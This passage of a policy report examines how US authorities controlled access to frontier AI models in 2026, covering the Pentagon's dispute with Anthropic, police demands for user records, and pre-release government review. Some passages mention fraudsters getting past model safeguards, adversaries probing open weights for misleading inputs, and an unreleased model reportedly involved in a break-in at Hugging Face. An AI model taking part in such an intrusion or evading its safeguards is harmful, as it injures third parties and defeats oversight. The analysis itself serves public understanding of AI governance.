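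### Who controls whose access

In the Pentagon's memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it had delivered a model it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. An update meant training a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. It also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque inner workings.

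If the Pentagon had broken its promise on surveillance or weapons, Anthropic would have had no technical means of stopping it and might never have found out. Anthropic had more influence through training, because a model that has learned to refuse a task will refuse it wherever it runs. According to Stanciuc, the D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court described one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve it. A developer can also decline to supply its next model, which leaves a military that depends on that developer without a good alternative.

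A commander has reason to worry about a supplier's conditions even if the supplier can't enforce them. Michael said Anthropic told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The two sides also argued over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way, though Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

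This is a good argument for choosing another supplier, and hardly anyone disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. Former national security officials who opposed the designation said that Anthropic could configure its products as it liked and that the Pentagon could refuse to buy them, according to MLex's *Anthropic risk designation 'punishment,' former national security officials say* (2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its vendors. The argument is a much weaker justification for Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which covered work unrelated to the military.

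That ban also gave the government most of its power over Anthropic. The Pentagon's own agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A government that is a small customer can still do a lot of damage to a developer if it can make larger customers choose between the two.

These measures left public access to Claude intact and took it away only from the government's own staff and contractors. Even for those users, the policy was inconsistent. By May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's newer models, according to Axios.

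### What denial would have to prevent

Most public evidence of how China's armed forces use open-weight models comes from procurement notices, exhibitions and research papers. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's AI, and that units of the People's Liberation Army had named DeepSeek in procurement notices. In November 2024 Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to enforce them on copies running on other people's computers.

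Such documents are good evidence of what China's military is interested in, but weaker evidence of what its units use every day. They also suggest two reasons why it is hard to keep AI models from China's military. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so US limits on access to American models would not have kept its models from the Chinese army, except perhaps by making distillation harder. The United States could have prevented the army's use of Llama only by stopping Meta from releasing the weights, which would have kept them from everyone else too.

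Denying access is more practical for closed models, because the developer can refuse customers and the government can use export controls to make it do so. But a foreign force can still use the best open-weight model, which is only months behind the best closed one in hacking, so an American restriction can deny it at most the difference in capability between the two.

### Why armed forces need a wide market

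The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, while developing one leading model costs hundreds of millions. The military is therefore getting models that businesses and subscribers have largely paid for. If a government restricted the best models to its armed forces and a few approved companies, it would have to replace much of that revenue or accept slower progress. Contractors would also be affected, since some build Claude into the products they sell to the government or use it to make those products.

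Open-weight models particularly appeal to armed forces, which keep their most sensitive data on networks cut off from the internet. A force can install such a model there, train it further on secret material and keep using it even if the developer objects. Memorandum 11 explicitly allows agencies to adapt open-source technology, and in November 2024, days after the report about ChatBIT, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and contractors. A closed model can also provide this independence, as Anthropic could not access Claude Gov after delivering it. But a force can start using an open-weight model without first negotiating terms of use with a reluctant supplier.

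Open weights also create a military risk. An opponent can download the same model, search for inputs that mislead it, and then try them against the version in the field. Further training of the fielded version may stop some of these inputs from working, but a force could not count on that. The risk matters more for a model that helps to identify targets than for one that drafts maintenance reports.

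A wide market also lets an armed force switch suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold "any veto power" over it. He could say so because several companies were selling models good enough to test as replacements. If the government allowed only one or two companies to build or sell the strongest models, each would have the kind of influence over the Pentagon that Hegseth objected to.

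### When a closed lead pays

Exclusive access to a more capable AI model is worth most to an armed force when the force can use it quickly and the benefit depends on the opponent not having it. Searching an opponent's networks for flaws meets both conditions, for armed forces and intelligence agencies alike. In April 2026 the NSA reportedly began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model within weeks of its announcement. A small expert unit that can adopt a model this quickly can benefit from a lead that lasts only a few months.

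A whole defence department moves much more slowly. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a top-secret facility clearance, and in March 2026 it gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Litigation complicated that timetable, so it is only a rough guide to how fast the Pentagon can change models. But if a rival needs four to seven months to catch up and the Pentagon needs about six to bring a new model into general use, most of the lead is gone before most of the force has benefited. The Pentagon would probably gain more from giving its own staff models sooner than from delaying others' access further.

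An armed force gains from using a good model for translation, logistics, software maintenance and paperwork even if its opponent has one too. For these tasks it benefits from wide use of the model, which brings more suppliers and lower prices and lets civilian customers find many of the faults first. The case for restricting access to keep a lead is therefore strongest for a few specialised functions, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A developer can restrict those functions in a public version, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2.

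## What police want, and the case for identifying users

Police gain less than intelligence services from keeping a model scarce, and more from knowing who used it, because they have to connect a crime to a named person and prove it in court. They normally have to show where their evidence came from so that the defence can challenge it, whereas an intelligence service may only need to know what a foreign ministry is planning, and usually wants to hide how it found out. An AI service with millions of customers suits police well if the company identifies those customers, keeps records and hands over the records when the law requires it.

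Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write emails to victims. A victim reports one, and investigators ask the email provider who opened the account. If the investigation leads to an AI company, its records might show how the user paid, when they logged in and from which network address. The user's requests to the chatbot could also be good evidence of intent. If the fraudster ran an open-weight model on a private computer, no AI company would have these records. Investigators would have to find the computer first, and it might not have kept a history.

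Records from everyday language tools already turn up in criminal cases. The National Crime Agency's *Online Harms* (2026) describes a London IT worker who posed as a teenage boy online and coerced children into sexual acts. The agency, which leads Britain's work against serious and organised crime, found 204 Google Translate entries in which he had translated instructions into Russian and Polish. He pleaded guilty to 41 charges and received a 25-year sentence.

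### Measured losses and warnings

Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of this, or about 4%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The table shows some of the main types. Its second-last row combines the five types that the FBI groups as cyber threats.

| Type of complaint | AI-related complaints | Reported losses |
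|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to obtain payments) | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million |
| Data breaches, malware, ransomware, botnets and SIM swaps | 144 | $6.3 million |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million |

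Investment fraud made up about 71% of the AI-related losses, and hacking less than 1%. Only 16 of the complaints concerned ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, and those complaints listed no losses. This is weak evidence that there was no harm, because the FBI warns that its ransomware figures usually leave out lost business and repair costs, and that some organisations report no amount.

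The $893 million could be wrong in either direction. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud do not realise that the scammers used AI, which would make the figure too low. But a complaint counts as AI-related if AI featured in it, even if the scam would have worked without AI. The FBI did not record the category in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine.

British assessments also give little sign of a jump in criminals' hacking ability in 2025. The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) concluded that the threat from cybercrime had not changed, although the harm had grown because of a few very damaging attacks. One of them, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. The agency found no substantial change in the threat from fraud, and saw only "incremental improvements" in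 malware written with AI. However, its comparison covers the year to September 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it excludes any criminal use of the much stronger models of 2026.

Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) predicts that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will raise the threat from online fraud to "unprecedented levels". It reports that fraud centres already use voice chatbots to screen potential victims before a person takes over the call, but it gives no figure for the resulting losses. The National Crime Agency expects AI to automate parts of cyber attacks over the next five years. These forecasts are not measurements, but they deserve some weight because the agencies see cases that outsiders don't.

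Most of the measured harm came from persuading people, which doesn't require a model that can find software flaws. A developer could withhold hacking functions from the public and barely reduce investment fraud. Identifying users might help more. Europol cites industry intelligence that fraudsters often rely on public models after bypassing their safeguards. If they use those models through a company's service, the company may have records of them.

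### Abuse images and private models

Records from AI companies are less likely to help police investigate child abuse imagery because, according to Europol, offenders often produce it with models they run offline. Police then have to look for the places where offenders share or sell the images.

In one case, a 28-year-old man ran a subscription service for AI-generated abuse images, with customers in 29 countries. Danish police arrested him in 2024, and in 2025 investigators from several countries identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests. Europol doesn't explain how they found the customers. But a subscription business has to communicate with its customers and take their money, while someone who makes images alone and keeps them doesn't have to contact anyone.

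The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed, identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025. This was 14% more than the year before, according to Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*. The number of videos grew much faster than the total. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives 3,443 videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385% from about 13 in 2024. Still images must therefore have fallen, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. These counts depend partly on where the charity looked.

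### Identity checks, logs and reporting duties

A service can ask new users for a phone number, a payment card or an official document. This check covers everyone who opens an account, but it is only as reliable as the credential. Europol describes a network of seven people who operated 40,000 SIM cards, with phone numbers registered to people in more than 80 countries. They rented the numbers to criminals, who used them to open over 49 million online accounts. AI has made documents less reliable too. The National Crime Agency reports that criminals have used AI-generated false documents to get past identity checks in order to commit fraud, launder money and smuggle people.

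Careful vetting of a few hundred organisations, as Anthropic does for its Mythos models, is harder to fool than an automated check on millions of people. But vetting an entire population that way would cost too much. Even a perfect check would miss a criminal who used somebody else's account or an open-weight model.

Europol has publicly called for stronger identity checks in the telecommunications industry and lawful access to the data that online services hold, but not for identifying every chatbot user. It is a fairly safe inference that police would want the same checks and access from AI companies.

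Europol complains that companies have often deleted data by the time investigators ask for it, and wants services to follow common rules on what they keep and for how long. Anthropic keeps logs for its Mythos models for 30 days by default, so they would normally be gone if a victim took two months to notice a fraud. A longer period would help only with users of services that follow the rule. A criminal could run a model privately or choose a provider in a country that doesn't cooperate.

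A reporting duty goes further by requiring the company to contact the authorities without waiting for a request. British rules now require certain services to register with the National Crime Agency and report child sexual abuse content, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act*. The rules apply to "user-to-user" services, where people can see what others post or send. A chatbot that only answers the person typing doesn't obviously fit that description. Britain plans to bring chatbots under its rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), but this is different from requiring companies to report users to the police.

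Police already get many leads from platforms. The National Crime Agency received more than 92,000 referrals about child abuse from online platforms in 2025. According to Police Professional's *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility*, the agency and police forces arrest about 1,000 suspected offenders a month, though it is unclear how many of those arrests began with a platform's report. A company can report only what it detects, so a duty to report does little about encrypted messages it cannot read and nothing about a model on an offender's own machine.

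### Britain's offence for image generators

A government can also make it a crime to possess the tool. Making or possessing AI-generated child abuse images was already illegal in Britain, but possessing a model adapted to make them was not. Parliament closed this gap in April 2026 with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 72, which applies to England and Wales, makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover both a file of model weights and a website that sells access to a model. The maximum sentence is five years.

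The offence lets police act earlier. If they find an adapted model on a suspect's computer, prosecutors don't have to prove that the suspect made any images with it. The offence also applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad, and to managers who knowingly let their company break the law. The Act creates similar offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The Scottish one is narrower because the banned output includes only photographs and images that resemble them, while elsewhere in the UK it also includes some images that don't look like photographs.

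The offence covers only models "made or adapted" to produce illegal images. A general image model that could produce them is not covered unless someone has adapted it for that purpose. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. Someone who misuses a general model commits a crime by making the images, but not by possessing the model. This keeps ordinary image models legal, but it also lets offenders download them legally.

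There are several defences and exemptions:

- People who received a generator without asking for it can escape conviction if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. So can people who didn't know what they had and had no reason to suspect it. In both cases the defendant has to prove it.
- Investigators, Britain's intelligence agencies and the online regulator Ofcom have defences for their work. Ministers can also allow other organisations to hold generators for testing.
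- A company that merely carries users' data is exempt. One that stores their files, such as a site for sharing models, is exempt if it didn't know about the generator and removed it promptly once it did.

The offence mostly does not apply to a foreigner who adapts a model abroad, unless the model or that person comes to Britain. Someone who adapts a model in Britain and keeps it private commits the offence, but the police may never find out. The offence can deter people and gives hosting sites a reason to remove files, but it cannot withdraw copies from circulation. In late August 2026, the official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offence as not yet in force.

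### Locked phones

Police have a different, less public interest in AI, which comes from their need to unlock suspects' phones. A phone may contain messages, photographs and chatbot conversations that investigators can't get from a company. If the suspect won't unlock it, police can use tools from companies such as Cellebrite. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Demystifying phone unlocking tools* (2026) reports that these tools exploit the same kinds of software flaws that researchers describe at conferences. The tools work only if the flaws are still unpatched on that phone, so police, like intelligence agencies, are worse off when makers find and fix them.

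There is good evidence that this happens. In October 2018 Apple blocked GrayKey, an unlocking tool that American police were using, according to MacRumors' *Cellebrite Unable to Unlock iPhones on iOS 17.4 or Later, Leak Reveals* (2024). The tool's makers later recovered some access, but documents in 404 Media's *Leaked Documents Show What Phones Secretive Tech ‘Graykey’ Can Unlock* showed that it could extract only partial data from iPhones running iOS 18, which was then new.

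Phone-unlocking companies keep finding new ways in. iPhones now restart themselves after a period without use, which puts their data back under stronger protection. One major company claims to have a way around this, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Police forensic tools may bypass key phone security feature*. In October, Schneier (2026) discussed a leaked Cellebrite document in *Possible new Cellebrite iPhone Radio Zero-Day*. The document advertised a new method as "more resilient to Apple's OS changes", which suggests that updates had been a problem for Cellebrite's customers.

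It is less clear whether AI has made the problem worse. If models help Apple and Google find flaws faster, police could lose unlocking methods sooner, but no police force seems to have said publicly that it has lost evidence this way. Cellebrite's *The Myths of Claude Mythos and the Future of Digital Forensics* denies that Mythos disrupts the company's technology. Cellebrite has an obvious reason to reassure its customers, but it could be right, since unlocking companies can also use AI to look for flaws. A phone in an evidence room also usually stops receiving updates, so police may still be able to open it with a flaw that its maker has since fixed.

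As with the flaws that intelligence agencies keep secret, limiting the public's access to flaw-finding models would do little to protect these methods if phone makers still had the models. There is no public evidence that police have asked for such a limit.

Police don't need a secret flaw in a phone if the law makes its owner unlock it. The Crime and Policing Act allows British border officers to require this of travellers they reasonably suspect of carrying child abuse images. Officers can then scan the phone in about 15 seconds for images already in a police database. According to the factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the scan detects only known images, so it would miss a newly generated one.

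### Punishing the crime

Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 targets criminal use of AI rather than access to it. The text published in the Federal Register directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to further another crime. The order relies on existing laws, including those on identity fraud, computer crime and fraud by electronic communication, and creates no new offence. It doesn't require developers to check their users or keep logs.

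Limiting access to a model affects everyone who might have used it, most of whom would have done nothing wrong, whereas prosecution affects only people accused of a particular crime. But prosecution comes after the damage, and only if investigators can identify the offender and bring them to court. Often they can't bring the offender to court. The National Crime Agency says criminals in other countries carry out the vast majority of cyber attacks on Britain. Punishment alone is therefore a weak response to attackers abroad, but an AI company can close a foreign criminal's account even when no police force can arrest him.

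The priority in section 4 also fits the FBI's figures poorly. It covers break-ins, but the five types of cyber threat made up less than 1% of reported AI-related losses in 2025. Adding all business email compromise, which sometimes involves a hacked account, brings the share to about 4%. Prosecutors can still charge someone who uses a cloned voice to sell a fake investment, but the order doesn't direct them to prioritize that case unless it involved a break-in. Trump may have been anticipating attacks that could not appear in the 2025 figures.

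### Privacy, anonymous speech and the police reply

Nearly everyone an identity rule would cover has committed no crime. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and use them to draft complaints about employers and governments. If they have to give their names and know the company keeps their conversations, some will stop asking. The loss is greatest for people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as a journalist's source or someone hiding from a violent partner. Once the records exist, officials can also seek them for purposes other than the one that justified keeping them.

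Criminals can also steal the records, and forcing AI companies to collect identity documents and keep conversations for longer would give them more to steal. The National Crime Agency itself warns that AI companion apps store very personal information, often with poor security, which exposes their users to extortion. It notes that in August 2025, 117 badly configured chatbots were leaking users' sexual fantasies. The FBI received more than 67,000 complaints about breaches of personal data in 2025, with losses of $1.3 billion.

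Europol replies that without data, investigators cannot identify suspects or protect victims, some of them children. It asks for lawful access under agreed rules, and accepts that police must respect fundamental rights and data protection. This is a persuasive case for letting investigators obtain a suspect's records with a court's approval, but a less persuasive one for keeping everyone's records in advance. The company would have to store the records before anyone was a suspect, and they could leak even if the police were careful.

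One compromise is to identify users and keep logs only for riskier functions, as Anthropic does with Mythos. This spares most people from being identified and logged, and could help police trace a hacker. But it would have missed most of the AI-related fraud in the FBI's figures, which needed only convincing text, voices and video. To catch those fraudsters through AI companies' records, police would need logs of the ordinary writing and conversation that most people use these models for.

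## Government review before release and approved lists of early users

In April 2026, Anthropic decided for itself who could use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of June, OpenAI was offering its new model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 companies, and the US government had approved the list. Between the two releases, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers show a model to the government before release and choose its first users with officials. Taking part is voluntary, but the government had other ways to pressure a developer that refused.

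### From Glasswing to the executive order

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and shared it through Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and Anthropic hoped they would use the model to secure the world's critical software, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else because it thought a public release would endanger critical infrastructure, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and called it a "step up" from earlier ones. The Institute concluded that the model could exploit "systems with weak security posture", which was a more modest claim than Anthropic's warning.

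Later that month Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, for a total of around 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the White House had told Anthropic it opposed the plan, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

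Officials worried about computing power as well as security. Some of them, including Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The NSA was one of the roughly 50 organisations already using Mythos, so officials may have feared that new customers would slow the service for the government, though this is an inference. The objection did not hold for long, as Anthropic extended the offer in June to about 150 more organisations, twice as many as it had proposed in April.

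On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, which it had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. The new agreements allow tests before and after release. Developers can give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers want these versions so they can see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals of dangerous requests.

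The public may never see the results of these tests. The Congressional Research Service noted that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI's tests are unclassified, but that does not require it to publish its findings about an American company's model.

In early May, the White House cyber office was also working on a broader framework under which the Pentagon would safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them, Axios reported. Officials argued for weeks about how restrictive and how compulsory testing of new models should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Trump delayed the executive order, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, and then issued a slimmed-down version, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic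 crackdown* (2026). He signed it on 2 June.

### A model's route through the order

Under section 3 of the order, a developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified tests. The NSA's director then decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. According to the text in the Federal Register, officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may not see its model's results.

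If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't limit how long those partners can then have the model before the public gets it, so the total delay for the public could be much longer than a month.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order states the purpose of early access, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but sets no criteria for choosing the partners. It also has no step at which officials approve the public release.

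Another part of the order is meant to widen access. It directs CISA to help agencies, states, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A small utility could in principle benefit from a model that the public doesn't have yet.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 5 limits the protection this gives developers. It preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including export controls, and states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer that thought officials were running a licensing scheme would have to sue under some other law, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon.

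The administration also gave up very little in Section 3(c). According to Just Security, it could not lawfully have required permits without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting Congress to pass a new one.

### Thirteen days with GPT-5.6

In late June 2026, before the order's framework existed, the White House's cyber and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios reported the request on 25 June and said it was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before, and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

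OpenAI's own tests partly support the comparison with Mythos. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench test while producing only about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not build a complete attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of its "critical" threshold for hacking, but acknowledged that such tests can't capture every way of using a model.

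The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI did not name them. Its announcement said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them.

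CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed the source's wording: "No such permission is required or granted." Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI didn't legally need permission but still waited until officials were satisfied.

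Google said on 21 July that it too had shown the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

### Who chooses the early users

After the June export directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 approved organisations, Quartz (2026) reported. The table compares the main lists of early users.

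| Model | Early users | Who chose or approved them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations | Anthropic | The Decoder |
| Mythos Preview, proposed expansion | About 70 more | Anthropic proposed them and the White House objected | The Star |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | About 20 companies | OpenAI, with government approval | Axios |
| Mythos 5, 26 June | About 100 organisations | The Commerce Department | Quartz |

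Developers also run their own vetted-access schemes. They need to know something about the user because they often can't tell the purpose of a request from the request alone. A company testing its own defences and a thief might both ask for a working exploit for the same flaw. OpenAI's public version of GPT-5.6 has filters that check answers as the model writes them. In riskier cases, the service pauses while a larger model reviews the conversation, and suspicious requests can lead OpenAI to review the whole account. These checks help separate a persistent attacker from a security researcher, but they can also block or delay legitimate work.

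OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber reduces that problem for verified users. Claw Times describes three levels of access for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards, and verified defenders get safeguards tailored to work such as analysing malware and checking patches. The third level is a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which can also help test exploits under controlled conditions. OpenAI offered it in a limited preview to people who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI also set up Daybreak, a consortium similar to Glasswing, for its cybersecurity model.

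CNBC reported on 17 July that the administration was now dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, citing two people familiar with the matter (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The companies would need approval for their partners through Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official denied this and repeated that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

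Gold Eagle may not have had this role. The order deals with the clearinghouse and with trusted partners in separate sections. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, likewise describes participation in Gold Eagle as voluntary and the review of frontier models as a separate process. But even if CNBC's sources named the wrong office, they could have been right about the practice, since officials had already approved the early users of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5.

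A place on such a list is valuable to a company that wants to protect its networks. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes trusted-partner status as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". But the law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that the government might, in return, ask partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration.

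### The unpublished framework

The administration went over its finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia at the White House on 4 August. The White House did not plan to publish the document, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so the public has had to rely on unnamed sources for its contents.

Sources in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) say a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". These criteria are broader than the order's, which refers only to hacking ability, and would give officials a lot of discretion. Officials from several agencies conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release instead of early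 versions.

During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Access would also be limited for "employees", which Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework restricts a company's internal use of its model. Internal use can also be dangerous. An unreleased OpenAI model had been involved in a break-in at another AI company, Hugging Face, that summer. But because companies submit models late, their staff could have used earlier versions for months before the restriction began.

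*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy confirmed it exempts open-weight models. Axios reported that the framework also states that nothing in it restricts such models after release. But before release, the developer of an open-weight model has the only copies and could let officials test it as easily as the developer of a closed one. Testing would arguably matter more for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

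The exemption spares American open-weight developers a delay and avoids asking Chinese companies to join a scheme they would probably refuse. But it leaves out the Chinese models that Washington worries about most. Nolan reported that some American developers feared losing customers to closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. They didn't know whether they could submit an open-weight model voluntarily.

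Axios also could not establish whether any allied governments would qualify as trusted partners, and the European Union declined to comment. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The models officials reportedly rejected

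VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on 6 December that the government was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He wrote that the NSA "occasionally slows" them and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". His article was mainly about a request that companies pause some codebreaking research.

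VandeHei did not name the rejected models or give dates or a legal basis for the rejections. He also did not say who told him about them or what happened to the models afterward. Officials may have kept them from the public or just sent them back for better safeguards. "Several models" could refer to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose restrictions were already public. If it includes others, the government has stopped or delayed releases that outsiders never heard about, which would be much more important.

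Two days later the NSA said that, "contrary to reports", it was not slowing down technology (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It did not mention rejected models, so its statement neither confirms nor rules out VandeHei's claim about them. VandeHei praised the government's involvement as "smart, proactive thinking" and had no obvious wish to make it look sinister. His report is worth taking seriously, but the claim about rejected models is a single sentence without a named source.

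It is also hard to reconcile with the White House's position in July that no permission was required or granted. A company may have agreed to withhold a model after officials objected, which would not have required a formal power to reject it. Otherwise, the government must have used a power that the order does not provide.

### Can a developer refuse?

The order has no penalty for refusing to take part. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the scheme could have gaps if major developers declined, which suggests that joining is optional. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its restriction of GPT-5.6 as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

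Anthropic's experience is the main reason to doubt that developers can freely refuse a review under the order. Within four months, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw two models. Neither measure was a punishment for refusing a review, but they showed other developers that the government could quickly take away customers and was willing to.

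In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the export directive was "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". Critics on the right have reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the scheme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also called it de facto licensing.

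These critics are inferring a threat from the order of events, and some evidence contradicts their reading, at least for GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. The same source said that officials intervened because of what GPT-5.6 could do and had not suddenly become more heavy-handed. OpenAI might therefore have agreed to a preview even without a threat. On the other hand, The Information reported that Altman told staff a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, so he evidently didn't think that ignoring the request would be faster.

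Comparing the delays helps explain why a company might agree. OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days. Anthropic spent 18 days under the export directive, from 12 to 30 June, according to a letter from five senators that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published. The difference is only five days, but OpenAI could expect a broad release within weeks, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using and negotiate their return. A developer preparing a launch might well prefer a short, agreed delay over one the government could impose at any time.

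A developer could also go to court, and Just Security expected judges to block any compulsory permit scheme that had no basis in statute. But a case might take so long that the model would no longer be a frontier model by the time its developer won. Anthropic waited six months for a final ruling from the district court in California on the Pentagon's measures, and then lost in another court on a related designation.

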